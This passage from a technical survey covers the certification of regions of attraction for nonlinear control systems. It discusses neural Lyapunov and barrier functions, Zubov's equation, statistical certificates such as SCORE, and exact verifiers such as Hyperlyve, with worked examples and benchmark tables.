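Another option is to verify the original equations without a model. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) consider systems x⁺ = f(x, w) with a known f and a disturbance w from a known set. A network learns a function that is near 0 at states from which the system converges quickly, and near 1 at states from which it may fail to converge or may violate a safety constraint. The training data come from simulations with random disturbances. Errors in these data can make the certified region smaller or prevent certification, but they cannot make a certificate wrong, because a separate verifier checks the result for every allowed disturbance.

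The proof works outward from the origin. Conventional analysis first gives a small ellipsoid from which the system is certain to converge. The verifier enlarges this ellipsoid by proving that the ellipsoid's quadratic function falls by at least a fixed amount per step in the surrounding ring. It then proves the same decrease for the learned function in a further ring and confirms that this ring's inner edge lies inside the enlarged ellipsoid. Trajectories that start within the further ring's outer edge therefore reach the ellipsoid and then converge to the origin. In the examples, the disturbance vanishes at the origin, whereas an error with a constant part δ would not.

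One example closely resembles Chen and colleagues' rational system but has a much shorter time step and an uncertain coefficient. Generating data took 1,369 seconds and training took 613, after which verification took 42 seconds on a data-center GPU. The certified region was larger than both the best ellipsoid and the estimate from the 2013 paper that introduced the system. In three other examples, Serry and colleagues also trained networks without disturbances. Two of these networks failed verification once the disturbances were included, so the training had to account for them. None of the examples has more than three state variables.

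*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) gives up the deterministic guarantee to reach higher dimensions. Given a candidate V in continuous time, it tests whether the maximum of V's rate of change is negative between a small sublevel set, already certified by other means, and a larger one. It runs many random searches for high values of this rate, keeps the highest result from each block of searches, and fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper endpoint to these maxima. The endpoint estimates the true maximum, which may be slightly higher than any value the searches found. SCORE accepts the larger set if an upper confidence limit for the endpoint is below zero and the distribution fits the data well enough.

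This goes further than taking the largest sampled value as a bound, as Chen and colleagues did for the model error. But the stated confidence is valid only if the searches have explored the region thoroughly, which a finite run cannot generally establish. If every search misses a narrow peak, the fitted distribution will not reflect it. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

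They tested SCORE on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional system whose true region of attraction is known. Sum-of-squares programming, an exact method for polynomials, certified 95 percent of the region. SCORE, at 99 percent confidence, certified 83 percent with the same polynomial and 37 percent with a simpler function of its own.

In a separate test with a ten-minute limit, SCORE handled 500 dimensions, while sum-of-squares programming reached 20 and the neural methods with SMT solvers reached 10 or fewer. However, the 500-dimensional system was linear, so the eigenvalues of its matrix already determine whether it is stable. The test therefore shows that the computation is fast, but not that the searches would find the worst state of a nonlinear system of that size.

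## Lyapunov functions that are themselves neural networks

The quadratic forms in the 2021 papers limit the possible shapes of a certified region. Wang and Fazlyab instead use a neural network as the Lyapunov function. They work in continuous time, where the state x changes at a rate f(x, u), and train a second network as the controller that chooses the input u. They want a controller with the largest possible region of attraction and a Lyapunov function that certifies as much of that region as possible.

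The usual training loss does not reward a larger certified region. It sums three penalties over sampled states: V(0)², any amount by which V is negative, and any rate at which V rises along a trajectory. The function V = 0 has zero loss but certifies nothing. A valid Lyapunov function can also have zero loss and certify only a small region, as x₁² + 4x₂² did in the first section.

*Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang and colleagues, adds the term (‖x‖ − αV)² to the loss. This rules out V = 0, but it also pulls the level sets of V toward circles, which fit a long, thin region of attraction poorly.

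### Zubov's equation

Wang and Fazlyab start from a function that identifies the true region of attraction. For a fixed controller, let V(x) be the integral over time of the state's distance from the origin, along the trajectory that starts at x. V is finite inside the region and grows without limit toward its boundary. A network cannot represent infinite values, so they compress V to W = tanh(αV), where α is a positive constant. W is 0 at the origin and approaches 1 at the boundary.

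Along a trajectory, V falls at the rate ‖x‖, because the distance already covered drops out of the integral. By the chain rule, W changes at the rate −α(1 − W²)‖x‖. Writing Ψ for α(1 + W)‖x‖ gives Zubov's equation,

∇W·f = −Ψ(1 − W).

The left side is the rate at which W changes along a trajectory. It is negative inside the region, except at the origin, and zero at the boundary, where W = 1.

The one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³ shows this exactly. States between −1 and 1 converge to 0, −1 and 1 are equilibria, and all other states diverge. For x between 0 and 1, V must fall at the rate x while x falls at the rate x − x³, so the slope of V is 1/(1 − x²). Hence V = artanh|x|, and with α = 1, W = |x|.

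For positive x, W has slope 1, so the left side of the equation is −x + x³. Since Ψ = (1 + x)x, the right side is −(1 + x)x(1 − x), which also equals −x + x³. The set where W is below 1 is exactly the region of attraction.

Integrating the distance gives the solution a corner at the origin, although Zubov's theorem assumes a continuously differentiable W. Integrating x² instead would give W = x²/(2 − x²), which is smooth and also reaches 1 at the boundary. A smooth network can only round off the corner, so its lowest point may lie slightly away from the origin.

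Training on the equation alone does not determine W either, because the constant W = 1 solves it everywhere, just as V = 0 satisfied the older loss.

### Training the function and the controller

The method borrows its structure from reinforcement learning, where a critic evaluates a controller and an actor improves it. The critic is the network for W, and its loss has three parts:

- the square of W(0);
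- the squared difference between W and tanh(αV) at 8 starting states, with V computed by simulating the system from each;
- the squared error in Zubov's equation at 64 sampled states.

The second part keeps W from collapsing to 1 if enough of the simulated trajectories converge. When the sampling region is much larger than the region of attraction, most trajectories do not converge, and Wang and Fazlyab warn that W can then collapse to 1.

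The actor is the controller, and its loss is the average of ∇W·f with the gradient scaled to length 1. Training therefore favors inputs that push the state quickly down the slope of W. The scaling gives flat and steep parts of W equal weight.

There is good reason to expect this to enlarge the region. Suppose V is exact for the current controller, and a new controller makes V fall at least as fast at every state. Wherever the current controller converges, V is finite and the distance integral under the new controller is at most V, so the new controller converges there too. This argument is only a guide when W is approximate and the sample of states is finite.

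A random initial controller may send every trajectory away from the origin. To prevent this, another term pushes W toward 1 on the edge of the region of interest, which is twice as wide as the sampling region. Both networks update in the same step, and each update holds the other network fixed.

Motors and steering have limits, so the controller must produce only permitted control inputs. Suppose these form a polyhedron with corners v₁ to v_M. The network outputs M numbers, which softmax turns into positive weights that sum to 1. The control input is the weighted average of the corners, which always lies inside the polyhedron. This avoids projecting forbidden inputs onto the polyhedron, which would generally require solving an optimization problem each time.

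For a single input between −1 and 1, the two weights reduce to a tanh function. The experiments use tanh directly, so they do not test the method on more complicated polyhedra.

### What dReal checks

After training, the SMT solver dReal checks three conditions for a level c between 0 and 1:

- W(x) > W(0) at every state in the region of interest with W(x) < c;
- W falls along the trajectory at each of these states;
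- W > c on the whole edge of the region of interest.

The first condition compares W(x) with W(0) because the network's sigmoid output is never exactly zero. The third keeps trajectories from escaping while W decreases. Bisection then finds the largest c that passes.

The first two checks leave out a small ball around the origin to avoid numerical errors, so they prove only that trajectories reach the ball. In the bicycle example below, the equations as printed make the heading error change at a rate of −1 at the origin when the steering input is zero, so the origin is an equilibrium only if the controller outputs exactly the right steering angle there. The checks could miss a small error in that angle because they leave out the ball.

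### Four systems with two states

The main experiments cover four systems, each with two states and one input between −1 and 1. The double integrator is a cart pushed by a force, and the Van der Pol system is an oscillator with nonlinear damping. The pendulum must balance upright, and the bicycle must follow a path. The last column of the table gives each verified level of W converted back into V.

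| System | Hidden units, Lyapunov function | Hidden units, controller | α | Verified level of W | Same level in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 17.3 |
| Van der Pol | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Inverted pendulum | 20, 20 | 5, 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Bicycle tracking | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The share of the region that passed depends on α as well as the level. In the one-dimensional example, a level of 0.7 covers 70 percent of the region with α = 1 and 94 percent with α = 0.5.

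Wang and Fazlyab report that their verified regions are two to four times larger than those of the other methods, but they do not give areas for the individual systems. They compare their method on all four systems with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller with its own quadratic Lyapunov function. They compare it with *Neural Lyapunov Control* only on the pendulum and the bicycle, because that method's code does not support the other two.

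The regulator's regions are smaller than they need to be because the check requires the control input to stay within its limits throughout the sublevel set. This excludes states where the input would saturate. For the double integrator, the regulator is u = −(x₁ + √3x₂), and the check limits its region to an ellipse that reaches only 0.71 in each coordinate.

Yet the same controller, clipped at −1 and 1, brings the cart to rest from every starting state. Let y = x₁ + √3x₂, and let s(y) be y clipped to [−1, 1]. The function ½x₂² + ∫₀ʸ s(r)dr falls at the rate √3·s(y)², and the only trajectory that stays on the line y = 0 is the origin. The gain reported on this system therefore reflects a restrictive certificate for the controller, not a weakness of the controller itself.

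An appendix adds the three-state Lorenz system, which is chaotic without control at the chosen settings. Here dReal verified the level 0.2, but searching for a larger one took too much computation.

This approach is more flexible, but training two networks is not convex, so it lacks the termination guarantee of the 2021 search for P and may stop at a poor solution. The solver runs only after training, and the learner does not use its counterexamples. If no level passes, the user must change the settings and train again, with no assurance that the next attempt will come closer.

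### A convex last step

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024) recover part of the old guarantee for barrier functions in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*. A barrier function B is at most 0 on the starting states and positive on the states the system must never enter. In discrete time, it also satisfies B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x) for some γ ≥ 0, so once B is at most 0, it stays at most 0.

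Their B is a vector of several such functions, and a matrix A of nonnegative numbers replaces γ. Simpler functions can then suffice. In one linear example, a pair of linear functions works where no single one does.

The network has the form B(x) = Cφ(x) + b, where φ is all layers but the last. Ordinary training first adjusts everything, including the matrix A. If verification fails, the method freezes φ and A and tunes only C and b. At any given state, φ(x) and φ(f(x)) are then fixed vectors. Since A, which multiplies C, is also fixed, each condition is a linear inequality in C and b. The method can then use the analytic-center search from 2021, taking its features from the network instead of from x and its successors.

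If the set of valid choices of C and b contains a ball of radius ε, the search ends within O(d²/ε²) rounds, where d is the number of entries in C and b. In the two experiments d is 55 and 210, while the full networks have 975 and 17,110 parameters. If the inequalities are inconsistent, no last layer works with these features, and the whole network has to resume training. The bound does not cover this outer loop of retraining.

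Both systems already had neural controllers. Chen and colleagues ran each setting eight times with a two-hour limit, using two verifiers, a mixed-integer solver and α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on a GPU.

| System | Verifier | Successes with tuning | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Same | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Six-state quadrotor | Mixed-integer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
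| Same | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

A difference of five to three could easily be chance. Overall, though, 23 of 32 runs succeeded with tuning and 13 without.

The same step should work for a neural Lyapunov function if the controller is fixed, because V(x) > 0 and the decrease condition are also linear in the last layer. In Wang and Fazlyab's network, it could tune the layer just before the sigmoid, because the sigmoid does not change whether the output rises or falls. It could not tune the controller at the same time, and it would not favor valid functions with a large region of attraction over those with a small one.

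### Exact certification of ReLU candidates

The 2025 tutorial by Drgoňa and colleagues presents the Zubov loss as the solution to trivial solutions and badly shaped level sets, and illustrates it with the bicycle. It describes the region of attraction as a margin of robustness against uncertainty. Its list of open challenges includes the amount of computation needed for verification in high dimensions, with mixed-integer methods as an example.

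One recent response, *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), goes back to listing the pieces of a ReLU network, which the 2021 papers had tried to avoid. It does this for candidates with one hidden layer. The candidate V is affine on each piece, so its lowest value there lies at a corner, and checking the corners determines whether V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the system's equations are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. However, the optimizer relies on samples and is certain to find the worst state only as the samples become infinitely dense.

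A second *Hyperlyve* paper, by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), replaces the sampling with guaranteed bounds and allows several hidden layers. The algorithm moves from piece to piece across their shared faces, one layer at a time, and runs in parallel on many processor cores. On each piece, it computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V and keeps splitting the piece until the bound is negative or it finds a counterexample. It sends the learner a counterexample from every piece that fails.

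The times below include learning and verification, with a limit of one hour per run. The baselines are two tools, Fossil and LyZNet, and a 2025 method by Li, Zhong and colleagues. LyZNet and the 2025 method use Zubov's equation.

| System | States | Hidden units in V | Pieces | Hyperlyve, seconds | Fastest rival, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y | 2 | 8, 8 | 73 | 8.3 | 11.6 |
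| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 37 | 11 | 318 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 | 251 |
| Robot arm, neural controller | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 3,194 | None succeeded |
| Epidemic on 3 nodes | 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 85 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Epidemic on 10 nodes | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 | None succeeded |

For the robot arm, verifying the final function took 143 seconds, so most of the time was spent finding it. Two leading general-purpose verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, could not verify the same function within an hour. On an earlier candidate that failed on just one piece, Hyperlyve found the counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 3,160.

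Hyperlyve does not train controllers, so these results do not replace Wang and Fazlyab's method. The Lorenz system in the table also has much milder settings, under which it is stable without control. Small networks suffice partly because the systems are well-behaved. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a ReLU candidate is positive away from the origin is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network.

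The certified areas also need careful comparison. Hyperlyve checks the Lyapunov conditions throughout a box, and Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, whereas the two Zubov-based methods certify a region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in the box may leave it, as in the first section. For the first system in the table, the box extends to 10 in each direction, but when the system starts at (10, 10), x climbs to about 8,100 before it falls. The system still converges, but a function checked only inside the box cannot prove it. In the epidemic models, the states are infection levels that always stay between 0 and 1, so the certificate covers the whole box.

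Hyperlyve still leaves out a box of half-width 0.000001 around the origin, compared with about 0.0001 for Fossil and 0.01 for LyZNet. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, close this gap for the smooth candidate V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx, where φ is a tanh network with one hidden layer. Since P is positive definite, V is positive away from the origin for any network weights.

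Near the origin, they bound how far the system departs from its linearization and construct P so that V is guaranteed to decrease throughout a small neighborhood. The solver dReal then only needs to check the states farther out, where rounding errors are less of a problem.

Their loss also directly rewards a larger estimated region, without using Zubov's equation or simulated trajectories. It counts the grid points in that region, including a point only if V decreases there and at every grid point where V is equal or lower. Gradient descent needs a smooth version of this count, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of points.

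Both this method and Hyperlyve assume smooth dynamics, so neither covers the ReLU controllers or the pendulum with an elastic wall from the 2021 hybrid-systems paper.
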